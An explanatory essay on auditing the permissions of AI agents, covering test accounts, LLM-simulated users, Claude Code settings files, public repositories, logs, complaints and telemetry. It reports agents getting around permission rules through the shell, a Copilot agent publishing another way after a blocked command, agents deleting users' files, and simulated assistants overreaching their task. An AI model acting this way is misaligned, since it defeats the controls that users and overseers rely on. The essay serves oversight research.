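The best-known test of this kind examined how Perplexity reads web pages. Cloudflare, which protects websites and sells tools for blocking bots, described it in August 2025 in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Cloudflare set up new domains that no search engine had indexed and used their robots.txt files to tell all automated visitors to keep out. When it asked Perplexity about these domains, the answers included details of their content. Cloudflare also reported that when websites blocked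 Perplexity's declared crawlers, an undeclared crawler posing as an ordinary Chrome browser sent requests instead.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a cloud browser service that other companies also use. It also argued, as it had in its dispute with website owners, that an assistant fetching a page for a user isn't a crawler.

The first of these replies is a serious objection to Cloudflare's claim that Perplexity made millions of requests a day across the web. Cloudflare attributed those requests to Perplexity based on technical traits that another customer of the same browser service might share. The objection is much weaker against the test with the new domains, because hardly anyone else had a reason to visit them and their content appeared in Perplexity's own answers. The lesson for auditors is to rely on sites that nobody else would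 visit and to be careful about extrapolating from them to the whole web.

### Letting a language model play the user

A scripted test account does the same thing every time, which is ideal for checking whether a "Blocked" setting blocks. It is less suitable for studying weeks of ordinary use, so researchers can have a language model play the user, who has to answer the agent's questions and react to its mistakes.

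In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 test accounts on the social network X for just over three weeks, starting on Election Day in November 2024. GPT-4o controlled each account, following one of 14 personas with set traits such as age, location and political outlook. It read each post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

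The clever part of the design is that it separates how a user behaves from what the platform can see about the user. In an audit of real people, older users may see different posts because the platform responds to their age or because they click on different things. Morosini and colleagues gave each persona 80 accounts with the same instructions. Twenty were a baseline, and three other groups of 20 each changed one visible signal: age, gender or location. They were then estimating

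*effect = E[outcome | new signal, same behaviour] − E[outcome | baseline signal, same behaviour]*

where E is the average over accounts. The "same behaviour" is a fixed set of instructions, so accounts can still end up doing different things once the platform shows them different posts. That is part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

The algorithmic feed showed 39% more toxic content than the chronological one. The demographic signals mostly had effects close to zero when averaged across personas. But for individual personas, 26 of 252 estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level, about twice as many as chance alone would produce, and some effects ran in opposite directions. An audit that averaged over all users would have missed most of this variation.

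Although none of this was about permissions, an auditor could use the same design to study them. The auditor could give the same persona to free and paid accounts on an agent platform and compare the share of emails sent without a permission prompt. Or the auditor could compare two personas on the same subscription, one that approves everything and one that reads each request carefully, to see whether the platform starts prompting the first one less often. Either test would be tedious to run by hand.

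On an agent platform, unlike on X, both the simulated user and the system under test are language models, so either can cause a difference between two runs. If the simulated user phrases a request more permissively in one run, the agent may reasonably skip the prompt. Auditors therefore need to save the simulated user's messages as well as the agent's actions, and should confirm any important finding with a fixed script. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may not react as a real person would, but note that their comparison between signals doesn't require a perfect imitation. GPT-4o only has to behave the same way across accounts, and realistically enough for the platform to respond.

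Auditors can also use a model to record findings, provided somebody checks it first. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) describes a sensible way to do this. The researchers wanted to know how often data brokers use manipulative designs to obstruct people who ask for a copy of their data. They took 475 website links from California's registry of brokers, went through the request process themselves on some of the sites, and labelled what they found. They then tested different instructions for a browser agent against those labels before running the agent with the best instructions on the remaining sites. An audit of permission menus could follow the same order.

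### What a fresh account misses

Every account in the X study was new, and Morosini and colleagues warn that the platform may treat established users differently. Bodo and colleagues point out more generally that each person's experience of a personalised service differs from everyone else's by an unknown amount, and that usually nobody else sees it. On an agent platform, a long-standing user may have clicked "don't ask again" dozens of times and connected several services, including some they have forgotten about. The agent may also remember old conversations. A new account is therefore good evidence of the defaults for new users, but much weaker evidence of what a long-standing user's agent can do.

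Researchers can deliberately build up some history, as Jarin and colleagues did by holding a series of conversations with each agent before testing its memory. They could also approve requests for a few weeks and see what changes. But this produces only the history the researchers thought to create, so it can miss the connections that people often leave in real accounts because they forgot about them.

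Staged releases cause a different problem. Companies often switch on a feature for some accounts before others, so two accounts created on the same day may have different defaults for reasons unrelated to subscription or region. If a company has given a feature to a random fifth of accounts, there is about a one in three chance that five test accounts will all miss it. Auditors can reduce the confusion by testing all the cells within a few days and rechecking the baseline account at the end. If the baseline has changed, they can't safely attribute a difference between cells to the type of account.

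Enterprise platforms are the largest gap in what test accounts can cover. Their permissions matter a great deal because some of their agents run with no person involved. But a researcher may need a company account and a sales contract to buy one, and platforms' terms may ban false accounts. Jarin and colleagues used only free accounts. Where a vendor offers a trial, an auditor can record the default settings and run the usual tasks. The trial won't show which settings a bank's or hospital's administrator has chosen, including any approvals turned off, or what data the agent can reach there. To learn that, the auditor needs a customer willing to share its settings.

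## What do public configuration files and source code reveal?

Some programmers publish their agent settings, which lets auditors see real users' choices that a test account can't show. Coding agents, which write and run software, keep their permissions in configuration files, and people often store these files in a project's repository, the folder that holds its code and history. Many repositories are public on the website GitHub, so an auditor can download thousands of real settings. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, suggest using these settings to compare projects that give their agents a lot of freedom with projects that supervise them closely. Some agents' source code is also public, so an auditor can look up their default settings.

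### How a settings file works

Claude Code reads its permissions from files such as `settings.json`. A short one could look like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test)", "Bash(python:*)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push:*)"],
    "deny": ["Read(./.env)"]
  }
}
```

Each entry names a tool and, in brackets, the uses it covers. "Bash" is the tool that runs shell commands.

| Entry | Effect |
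|---|---|
| Allow `npm test` | The agent can run the project's tests without asking |
| Allow `python:*` | The agent can run any Python program without asking |
| Ask for `git push:*` | The user sees an approval prompt before the agent uploads code |
| Deny reading `.env` | The agent can't open this file, where programmers often keep passwords |

The second entry permits much more than it appears to, because the agent can write a Python program that does almost anything and then run it. Such a program might open the `.env` file, so one entry can weaken another.

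Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and stops at the first match, according to Anthropic:

*decision = block if a deny rule matches; otherwise prompt if an ask rule matches; otherwise run if an allow rule matches; otherwise follow the session's mode*

The program enforces these rules regardless of what the model tries to do. By contrast, "never push without asking" in CLAUDE.md, a file of plain-language instructions for the agent, only influences what the model tries, so an auditor who finds it can't conclude that the program blocks unapproved pushes.

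Claude Code can apply several settings files at once. A "user" file covers everything a user does on their computer, a "project" file is shared with the team, and a "local" file holds one person's settings for one project. A company can add a "managed" file that nobody else can override. When ordinary settings conflict, the order of priority is managed, command line, local, project, user. Anthropic explains that permission rules merge instead. If a user's own file allows `git push` and the project's file has an ask rule for it, the user gets a prompt. If the company's file denies it, Claude Code blocks it, and no allow rule elsewhere can change that. A company can also make Claude Code ignore the permission rules in all the other files, as an example in Anthropic's *managed settings* guide shows.

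Someone who finds a project's settings file on GitHub therefore has one of up to four settings files and doesn't know the session's mode. In the mode that bypasses permission checks, deny rules still block actions but allow rules have no effect, according to Anthropic. A missing file also reveals little, because Anthropic says that installing Claude Code doesn't create one. The repository's owner could be using the defaults or keeping all their rules in their personal file.

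### What 3,171 repositories contained

In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to look for risky settings in public repositories and ran it in September 2026. They found 9,295 candidate repositories through GitHub topics, project descriptions, thirty curated lists and plugin marketplaces, then excluded about two thirds of them.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
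|---|---|---|
| No agent component | 3,065 | 6,230 |
| Only instruction files | 1,633 | 4,597 |
| One type of component and fewer than five skills | 1,322 | 3,275 |
| Duplicate or derived copy | 65 | 3,210 |
| Download or scan failed | 22 | 3,188 |
| Removed in a later pass | 17 | 3,171 |

Of the remaining repositories, 511 were collections of skills (reusable packages of instructions and scripts) and 2,660 were "setups", which combine at least two types of component. This sample favours people who advertise their agent tools and leaves out simple projects. The third step would have excluded a repository whose only agent file was a settings file that allowed everything, and reweighting the sample later could not correct for that exclusion.

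Kapner and colleagues found a broad execution grant in 67 setups, or 2.5%. This is a rule in a settings file that lets the agent run any shell command, or gives it broad use of a program that can run other code, as `python:*` does. Only 533 setups contained settings or hooks (scripts that run automatically at set moments), so most had nowhere to put such a rule. Among those 533, the rate was 12.6%. The rate would presumably be higher still among setups with an explicit allow list, but the researchers did not count those separately.

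Skills can also preapprove tools, and 101 setups had a skill that did so broadly. In Claude Code, this approval lasts only until the user's next message. Counting both kinds of preapproval, 165 setups (6.2%) preapproved broad execution. The study's headline figure is that 409 setups (15.4%) have a security exposure, but 260 of those have a different problem. Their configuration names an outside software package without pinning it to a specific version, so the code can change without anyone editing the file.

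A broad grant of permissions may be deliberate. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a programmer describes approving commands by category and building templates with more than 80 patterns, including ones that allow every use of Git, Python and the download tool curl. Kapner and colleagues don't assume that the grants they found were mistakes.

The study distinguishes three layers of evidence: whether a file contains a declaration, how a particular program interprets it, and whether anyone's agent actually uses it. The file alone shows that `python:*` is declared. Its meaning depends on the agent's documentation and version, and confirming its use requires observing a real installation. The study measured declarations and checked documentation for their meaning, but didn't measure use.

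The 2.5% therefore measures only what the files declare. The share of setups where the agent can run anything without asking could be lower, since Claude Code's Auto mode ignores rules this broad, or higher, since some people bypass the checks altogether. The effect of a line can also change while the file stays the same. For example, since version 2.1.257, a project file can no longer switch on Claude Code's bypass mode.

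### An error that two programs shared

Kapner and colleagues wrote a second program to check their scanner's findings. It downloaded the flagged repositories again and applied the same definitions, confirming 8,435 of the 8,547 findings it could settle, almost 99%.

Both programs were wrong about `find`. This command searches for files, but its `-exec` option can run another program on the files it finds, and its `-delete` option can delete them. The researchers therefore put the rule `Bash(find:*)` in the same category as rules that let an agent run anything. In Claude Code, however, a wildcard rule for `find` doesn't approve those two options, and Anthropic directs users who want to stop the resulting prompts to a separate heading.

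The second program could not have detected this error, because it checked only whether a file contained a rule that met the researchers' definition. The file did contain such a rule, but the definition was wrong. If two checkers make random, independent errors on 2% of cases each, they will both be wrong on the same case about once in 2,500. Their agreement is therefore good evidence against random errors, but not against a mistake in the instructions they both follow.

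The researchers found the error by comparing their rules with Claude Code's documentation. They removed 62 findings, 36 from settings files and 26 from skills. Sixteen setups had counted as having a broad execution grant only because of `find`. Without the correction, the total would have been 83 instead of 67, about a quarter too high.

One author also reviewed the findings by hand and agreed with the final labels 93.3% of the time. On the harder cases, which a language model had decided, agreement fell to 70.7%, a kappa of 0.23 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A human reviewer who works from the same definitions can also repeat any mistakes in them.

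Testing the rule would have been a better check. An auditor can put `Bash(find:*)` in a settings file, ask the agent to delete a dummy file with `find`, and see whether a prompt appears. Kapner and colleagues recommend building a set of these tests for each version of an agent, and acknowledge that they haven't exhaustively tested the other patterns they counted.

### Half a percent of what?

In June, *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) reported that only 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files, or 0.5%, declared any permission boundaries. This seems to contradict the finding that 2.5% of setups have overly broad permissions, since so few files declare permissions at all.

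The rates differ mainly because Madatha counted files, while Kapner and colleagues counted repositories. The 6,145 files came from 846 repositories, about seven each, and they include files of plain-language instructions such as CLAUDE.md, where a written permission wouldn't be enforced. Even if every repository had declared its permissions in a single file, only 14% of the files would have contained them. The 31 files came from at most 31 repositories, or 3.7% of the 846.

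The studies also differed in what they looked for and where, so neither rate can be converted into the other. Madatha looked for any declared list of permitted tools, broad or narrow, in repositories found through GitHub's search. Kapner and colleagues looked for overly broad grants in repositories that had already passed a filter for elaborate setups.

The 0.5% figure is also shaky. Madatha's program matched text patterns and produced 37 hits, six of them false. Nobody knows how many real declarations it missed, and Madatha calls the program fragile and the result only indicative. The paper contrasts the figure with the 33% of GitHub Actions workflows (files that automate jobs such as running tests) that declare permissions. But workflow files have a standard place for permissions, which agent configuration files lack. An agent whose file declares no permissions may still have limits, because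 its defaults still apply.

Madatha found that 10.1% of the files in the study were exact duplicates of files in other repositories, after adjusting for forks, which are copies of whole projects. The paper presents this as a finding about agent configurations, but about four fifths of the files are GitHub Actions workflows, so the rate for agent files alone could be quite different. Still, where people do copy a template, a count of repositories partly measures the template's popularity. Of the agent files, 58% had never changed after being added to the repository, although half were less than about four months old. A rule in an unchanged file may have been written for a version of the agent that behaved differently.

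### What stays hidden

Programmers can keep a file out of a repository by naming it in an ignore list, which is usually public. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) used these lists to estimate how much the public files leave out. On February 21, 2026, they searched 128,018 active projects for traces of coding agents and found agent files in 12,861. Another 2,606 had no agent files but mentioned them in their ignore lists, so about one in six of the projects that contain or mention agent files show none. Another 2,414 showed some agent files and ignored others.

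An entry in an ignore list doesn't prove that the file exists, since someone may have copied the list from another project. But the true amount of hidden configuration is probably much larger than these numbers. Robbes and colleagues found 12,951 more projects that never mentioned agent files and where the only sign of an agent's help was in the record of changes. Of the roughly 28,400 projects with any sign of an agent, fewer than half had an agent file that an auditor could read, and many of those files contain instructions instead of permissions.

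Personal permissions are especially likely to be missing from public repositories. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code creates a local settings file, it configures Git, the software that manages the repository, to ignore that file. A user's general settings are in their home folder, outside any project. Public repositories therefore contain mostly the project settings file, which people write knowing that colleagues will read it. Rules that someone adds for their own convenience are more likely to be in the local or general settings.

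Projects that hide their files also seem to differ from the rest. Among projects with some visible agent activity, agents had helped with more than a fifth of recent changes in 25% of those that showed their files and 16% of those that merely ignored them. Part of this gap may come from people who hide the agent's contributions as well as its settings.

Some programmers publish their personal settings in separate "dotfiles" repositories. Robbes and colleagues excluded about 500 of these because they aren't software projects, which makes sense in a study of how many projects use agents. These repositories would be a good place to start an audit of personal permissions, though people who publish their settings are probably more interested in configuration than most. Even a complete set of files wouldn't show how carefully anyone reads the prompts.

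### Looking up defaults in the source code

A settings file records the choices somebody made. If an agent's source code is public, an auditor can read it to learn what the agent does by default. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) does this for eleven agents, using the versions available in July 2026.

The defaults they found differ sharply. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, allows every action inside the project folder unless a rule restricts it. It prompts the user before the agent leaves that folder or reads a `.env` file, and when the agent seems stuck in a loop. Barbaste and colleagues call this the inverse of OpenAI's Codex, which can send a command to the user or an automatic reviewer for approval and uses the operating system to restrict what the command can reach. Pi, another agent, has no built-in permission checks on its tools. Its developers argue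 that users could easily mistake a partial barrier for real security.

Source code is stronger evidence than a help page because anyone can open the same version and find the same line. But the auditor has to find the code that applies. OpenCode's code, for example, contains a second permission system, "v2", which denies by default. Someone who read only that part would report the opposite of the default that Barbaste and colleagues describe. To be sure which system a user gets, an auditor should install and test the released program.

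Careful readers also make mistakes. In the April edition of their study, Barbaste and colleagues described Codex's rules as written in TOML, a simple format for settings, but the rules were already written in Starlark, a small programming language. An auditor relying on that description would have searched for the wrong kind of file. For Claude Code, the researchers used a circulating copy of the source code, which makes it harder to confirm that users run the same code. Even an authentic copy wouldn't show every default, because the company can switch Auto mode off from its own servers.

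In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) examined what difference the settings make. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder. They read code and ran experiments to determine which outcomes an agent could achieve in each mode, and whether it needed approval from a person or an automatic reviewer.

Their audit of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, is a good model because its conditions are explicit. It covers one exact version of the code, with a person at the keyboard, a project marked as trusted, no custom rules, no remembered approvals and no sandbox. In Default mode, the program normally asks before running a shell command, but it lets some commands that it classifies as safe run without confirmation. The agent could achieve 552 of the outcomes in this mode, 473 of them only with the user's confirmation. In Auto-edit mode, it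 could achieve the same 552 and needed confirmation for 382. In Yolo mode, it needed confirmation for seven.

In Plan mode, the agent could achieve only 76 outcomes, because Gemini CLI removes the shell tool. An auditor who reads only the permission rules could wrongly conclude that the user can approve a shell command, because the rules might return "ask" even though the agent has no tool to run it.

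OpenCode's Plan mode has the opposite problem. Barbaste and colleagues describe it as denying edits to everything except plan files. That is accurate about the setting but misleading about what can happen to the files. The rule restricts the editing tool, but the agent can still change files through the shell. Chen and colleagues found that the agent could achieve the same 537 outcomes in Plan mode as in the normal Build mode, without the user's approval for any of them.

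These counts show what an agent can do under the stated conditions, but not how often it does so. They are minimums, since any route the researchers overlooked could only raise them. They also give every outcome equal weight, so a mode with a lower count isn't necessarily safer.

### Counting installations from the internet

Researchers can also scan the internet for agents that respond to outside connections. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through apps such as WhatsApp, is an obvious target because it is popular and has extensive access to the user's computer. If its gateway, the part that receives instructions, is reachable from the internet, a scanner may be able to recognise and count it.

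Anyone using such a count should ask whoever ran the scan for its date, what kind of reply counted as OpenClaw, and whether the total refers to addresses or machines. Figures about OpenClaw are easy to combine wrongly. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) traces one set to the company Koi Security, whose first audit found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 in OpenClaw's marketplace. Later reports raised the number of malicious skills to 1,184 as the investigation widened. Dividing 1,184 by the first audit's total gives 41%, which is not a measured rate because the two figures come from different stages of the investigation.

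Outsiders can learn little about permissions from even an accurate count of exposed installations. According to Barbaste and colleagues, OpenClaw's gateway requires particular access rights for each type of request, so an installation that responds to a scanner may still reject a stranger's commands. A scan doesn't show which files or accounts the agent can use, or whether it asks its owner before acting, and logging in to find out could be illegal. Installations that scanners can't find may also be at risk. Li and colleagues list a serious OpenClaw flaw of a type that lets a malicious web page take over a connection through the user's browser.

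## What can ordinary users contribute?

People who use an agent every day have long histories, half-forgotten connections and settings they never meant to publish, which test accounts and public files lack. A crowdsourced audit gathers some of this information from many users. An auditor can survey them, ask for screenshots of their permission menus, collect their agents' logs, give them a browser extension that records approval prompts, or search for complaints they have already posted.

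| Form | Default | User setting | Effective permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | No, since people forget what they have changed | As people remember it | No |
| Screenshot of settings | Only from a new account | Yes, on that day | No, since another layer may override the menu |
| Donated log | Only from people who have changed nothing | If the log records the mode or the rule | Yes, for actions the agent attempted |
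| Browser extension | Only if installed before first use | If it also reads the settings page | Partly, through prompts, clicks and visible results |
| Public report | Rarely | If the person mentions it | Yes, for one event, if the evidence is good |

An extension also misses whatever happens in a desktop app or a terminal, the text window where many coding agents run. The main weakness of all five methods is that people who volunteer or complain differ from people who don't.

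### Lessons from YouTube and Facebook

Mozilla's browser extension RegretsReporter let YouTube users report videos they regretted watching. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 people volunteered, but only 1,662 of them, under 5%, submitted the 3,362 reports. YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos, but that could simply reflect how much of what people watch is recommended. Mozilla therefore also compared rates, and found that volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for.

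A second Mozilla study, *Does This Button Work?* (2022), is a better model for auditing permissions because it tested whether YouTube's controls did what users expected. The extension added a "Stop recommending" button for 22,722 volunteers, and Mozilla randomly assigned what clicking it did. For some people it sent YouTube "Not interested", for others it sent "Don't recommend channel", and for a control group it sent nothing. Compared with the control group, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations and "Not interested" prevented only 11%.

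The volunteers weren't typical YouTube users, but random assignment made the groups comparable with each other. An agent audit could randomly ask half its volunteers to switch from "Always allow" to "Needs approval", then count the actions that still run without an approval prompt. The audit should only ask people to make their settings stricter.

For its Citizen Browser project, the American news organisation The Markup paid a panel of Americans to install a desktop application, log in to Facebook through it and let it save what Facebook showed them. Panellists did not have to report anything, so the data covered ordinary days as well as alarming ones. Facebook had said that it had stopped recommending political groups around the 2020 election, but in January 2021 The Markup reported, using data from roughly 1,900 panellists, that the recommendations had continued. The design missed people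 who used Facebook only on their phones. Platforms may also object to automatic collection, as Facebook did to the Ad Observatory extension run by New York University researchers.

### What people say about prompts

Most of the evidence so far from users of agents concerns programmers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

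Users appear less careful when they are asked more specific questions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers about seven types of action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. For reading passwords and other sensitive files, 21% did so, and for using the internet or connected tools, 36% did. The two surveys are compatible, since someone can read most requests carefully and still approve every web search without a close look. Wu and colleagues also found that developers who carefully review an agent's code are about as likely as the others to approve its actions without close review (61% against 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

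Paying for answers attracts people who want only the money. Wu and colleagues offered $6 and received 492 submissions through social media and referrals, but only 124 passed their checks. On Prolific, a site that supplies research participants, 79 of 91 passed. Most of the rejected submissions were completed too quickly, but in five the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model, and one rejected answer began "A strong survey response would be:". An auditor who pays for screenshots should expect the same problem, and a screenshot of a settings menu is easy to fake.

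Even honest answers may not reliably predict what people do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in August with 113 Americans who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused each action. In the second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The third group wrote its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

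People who set their own rules blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the group that decided everything and 54% in the group with the model. Only the difference between 40% and 60% held up after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The people who set their own rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then they mostly said yes. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group.

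Before the simulated day, participants also said what they would want in some example cases. The rule-writing group was later asked to approve 56 overreaching actions that the same person had earlier answered "never" to, and they approved 24 of them. A survey would have recorded all 56 as not allowed, and a screenshot of their settings would have shown a row of "ask", which looks cautious.

Participants made these choices in a simulation, where the money and messages weren't real. The session took about 11 minutes, and the four categories were so broad that "ask" may have been the only sensible answer for some of them. Yan also added people to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, although the original sample gave a similar result. The experiment didn't measure how many real users choose "ask", or how often they approve the requests that follow.

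### What logs record

Logs don't depend on users' memories. Raw logs from coding agents contain the user's messages, every tool the agent called and what the tool returned, according to *TraceLab* (2026), a study of more than 430,000 tool calls. Donors don't need to have planned ahead, which matters because only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they log or audit their agents' actions.

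A single log entry can settle a question about effective permissions. *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a collection of public logs from agents that run on GitHub, includes one from a Copilot agent that was sorting bug reports. The agent tried to publish a summary with a shell command, and the log records that a rule against `cat` blocked it. The agent then published the summary another way. The software enforced the rule, but the rule didn't prevent publication. The owner may well have wanted the summary published, but an outsider can't be sure because the log omits the full prompt.

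Tool histories often don't show why an action was allowed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a history may show that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient or which policy permitted the action. Timing is only a weak substitute for this information, since a long pause between a tool call and its result could mean that a person was reading an approval prompt or that the command was slow.

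*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of donated sessions, with almost 18,000 from more than 700 public projects whose developers installed a logging tool and agreed to publish the results. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, a turn being one request and everything the agent does in response. Baumann and colleagues warn that these developers are early adopters. *AgentLogs* (2026) adds that the collection leans towards successes, because the tool ties each log to a saved change in the code. If an agent wrecks a project and its owner gives up, there may be no saved change to tie a log to. *AgentLogs* itself keeps failed sessions, but its agents work in fresh sandboxes in the cloud, so it can't show what people allow agents to do on their own computers.

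Some users contribute data to a study without having agreed to take part. Of the 20,574 sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), 14,789 are chat histories that the researchers found in public GitHub projects. The developers had published these histories, perhaps without thinking about who else was named in them.

### Complaints, and the people who make them

Public complaints are the easiest material to get. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, where users report bugs, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a public database of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, the programs that carry out a model's tool calls. Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly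 asked for the destructive action.

It would be wrong to call these 290 accidents. In 158 somebody confirmed actual harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage. The causes overlap, but several concern permissions:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The agent used the shell to get around a rule on another tool | 77 |
| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
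| The approval prompt didn't tell the user enough to judge the action | 31 |

The first row is the most useful to an auditor because it covers dozens of cases in which the agent could do more than its settings suggested. OpenCode's Plan mode has the same kind of gap. An auditor can try to reproduce each such report with a test account. In one report behind the study's wider findings, a user of Cursor, a coding product, turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

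The counts can't rank products by risk. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Copilot for 28, but the number of reports depends on three things at once:

*reports = uses × chance of harm per use × chance that someone reports it publicly*

Zhong and colleagues counted only complaints, and a product will collect more of them if it is popular or if its maker takes bug reports in public.

User reports can also mislead about the risk of a setting. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports (28%), close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. This similarity doesn't show that bypassing the checks adds little risk, because the reports cover 13 products while the session figure covers only one, and people who switched off the checks themselves may be too embarrassed to complain.

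Reports also over-represent harm that people notice. In 83% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell, users had noticed the damage immediately, partly because nobody reports a leak they don't know about. Security researchers reported the 8% of cases in which the victim remained unaware.

Collecting more reports or more volunteers doesn't fix this. Suppose a share *b* of users bypass permission checks, and they are *r* times as likely as other users to volunteer. Then:

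*share of volunteers who bypass = rb / (rb + 1 − b)*

If a quarter of users bypass the checks and those users are three times as likely as others to volunteer, they make up half of the volunteers, and recruiting more people the same way doesn't change that share. Weighting the sample to match the population helps only with traits that somebody has measured.

An auditor who recruits on forums where people discuss agent disasters would probably overestimate careless approval. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. Much of the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. A study that requires full logs might instead underestimate careless approval if it puts off people who have something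 to hide.

### What the company can see

Companies can study how people use their products without recruiting volunteers, because the products send back usage data (telemetry). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. Newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action to watching for trouble.

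That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions aren't a random sample of beginners. Those who kept the approval prompts on and found them unbearable may have quit. The 4.5% interruption rate in SWE-chat is reassuringly similar, although SWE-chat covers several agents and may define an interruption differently.

By August, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users may have become less careful, but the prompts or the mix of users may also have changed. The approval rate counts only prompts that appeared, so it excludes anyone who bypasses all of them.

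Most requests are harmless and should be approved, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people don't read them. In the same August article, Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they don't approve everything. Its experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence. Researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose, but the result is still hard to reconcile with nearly half of practitioners saying they read requests carefully.

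Telemetry covers the majority of users, who don't volunteer data, as well as refused prompts and private settings files. It also provides the totals needed to calculate rates, which volunteers can't supply. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written a rule allowing some shell commands, that "5%" allow any command, and that "another 43%" allow programs such as Python that can run almost anything. The share of active users with an extremely broad rule is therefore 48% if the last two percentages refer to all active users, or about 24% if they refer only to those with a rule. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear which is right, and outsiders have no data to check. Either figure is far above the 12.6% that Kapner and colleagues found among public setups with settings or hooks, which fits the suspicion that people keep their loosest rules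 out of public projects.

Even researchers invited by Anthropic can't check much. In a pilot this spring, the company let three outside groups design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations. Claude answered the researchers' questions about each conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Nobody could read the conversations to find mistakes. Some questions that had worked well on a public dataset produced misleading categories on the real conversations. There is a good privacy reason for restricting access, but it means outsiders have to trust Claude's classifications as well as the company.

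The company also chooses what to publish and when. Anthropic released the August figures in an article explaining why it was making Auto mode the default, and the figures support that decision. I wouldn't dismiss them for that reason.

No volunteer study comes close to the scale of these figures, and some of them, such as the number of people who bypass the checks, are unflattering. But they cover only one company's products. Similar figures for ChatGPT or Copilot would have to come from OpenAI or Microsoft, or from users.

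### A minimal donation

Existing donation studies tend to collect far more than an audit of permissions needs. For *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria uploaded their entire ChatGPT histories, 202,590 conversations in all. Software removed identifying details as soon as the files arrived, but the details had already left the donors' computers. Removing names may also not be enough to protect donors' privacy. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) is about what AI systems can still infer from donated histories after identifying details are removed.

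An audit of permissions can do without the conversations. A small program on the donor's device could turn each action into a record like this one:

```json
{
  "week": "2026-W49",
  "product": "Claude, web",
  "plan": "Pro",
  "session_mode": "manual approval",
  "tool_setting": "needs approval",
  "action": "send email",
  "recipient": "outside contact",
  "prompt_shown": false,
  "outcome": "sent",
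  "wanted": "unsure"
}
```

The record should include the product's version number if it has one. The program sends only the fields on a fixed list, so anything it doesn't recognise stays on the device. Messages, file contents, file names, web addresses, passwords and the full text of commands also stay there. A rule such as `python:*` becomes "any Python program". *TraceLab* similarly removed prompts, tool inputs and outputs before releasing its data.

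Researchers can't judge from these records alone whether an action made sense. The last field partly makes up for this by recording whether the donor wanted the action. The donor's device can also keep the original log for a few weeks, so that researchers can ask for a short excerpt when a record is surprising. They should also ask for a few random excerpts to catch fake records.

Third parties, such as a friend whose email ends up in a log, need more protection than donors because they haven't agreed to take part. The record therefore gives only the person's role, such as "colleague" or "outside contact". If researchers need to know whether two messages went to the same person, the program can assign a random label used only in that donation. Scrambling the email address with a standard hash function isn't safe, because anyone with a list of addresses can do the same and look for matches.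 Work accounts also contain an employer's data, so donors should leave them out unless the employer agrees.

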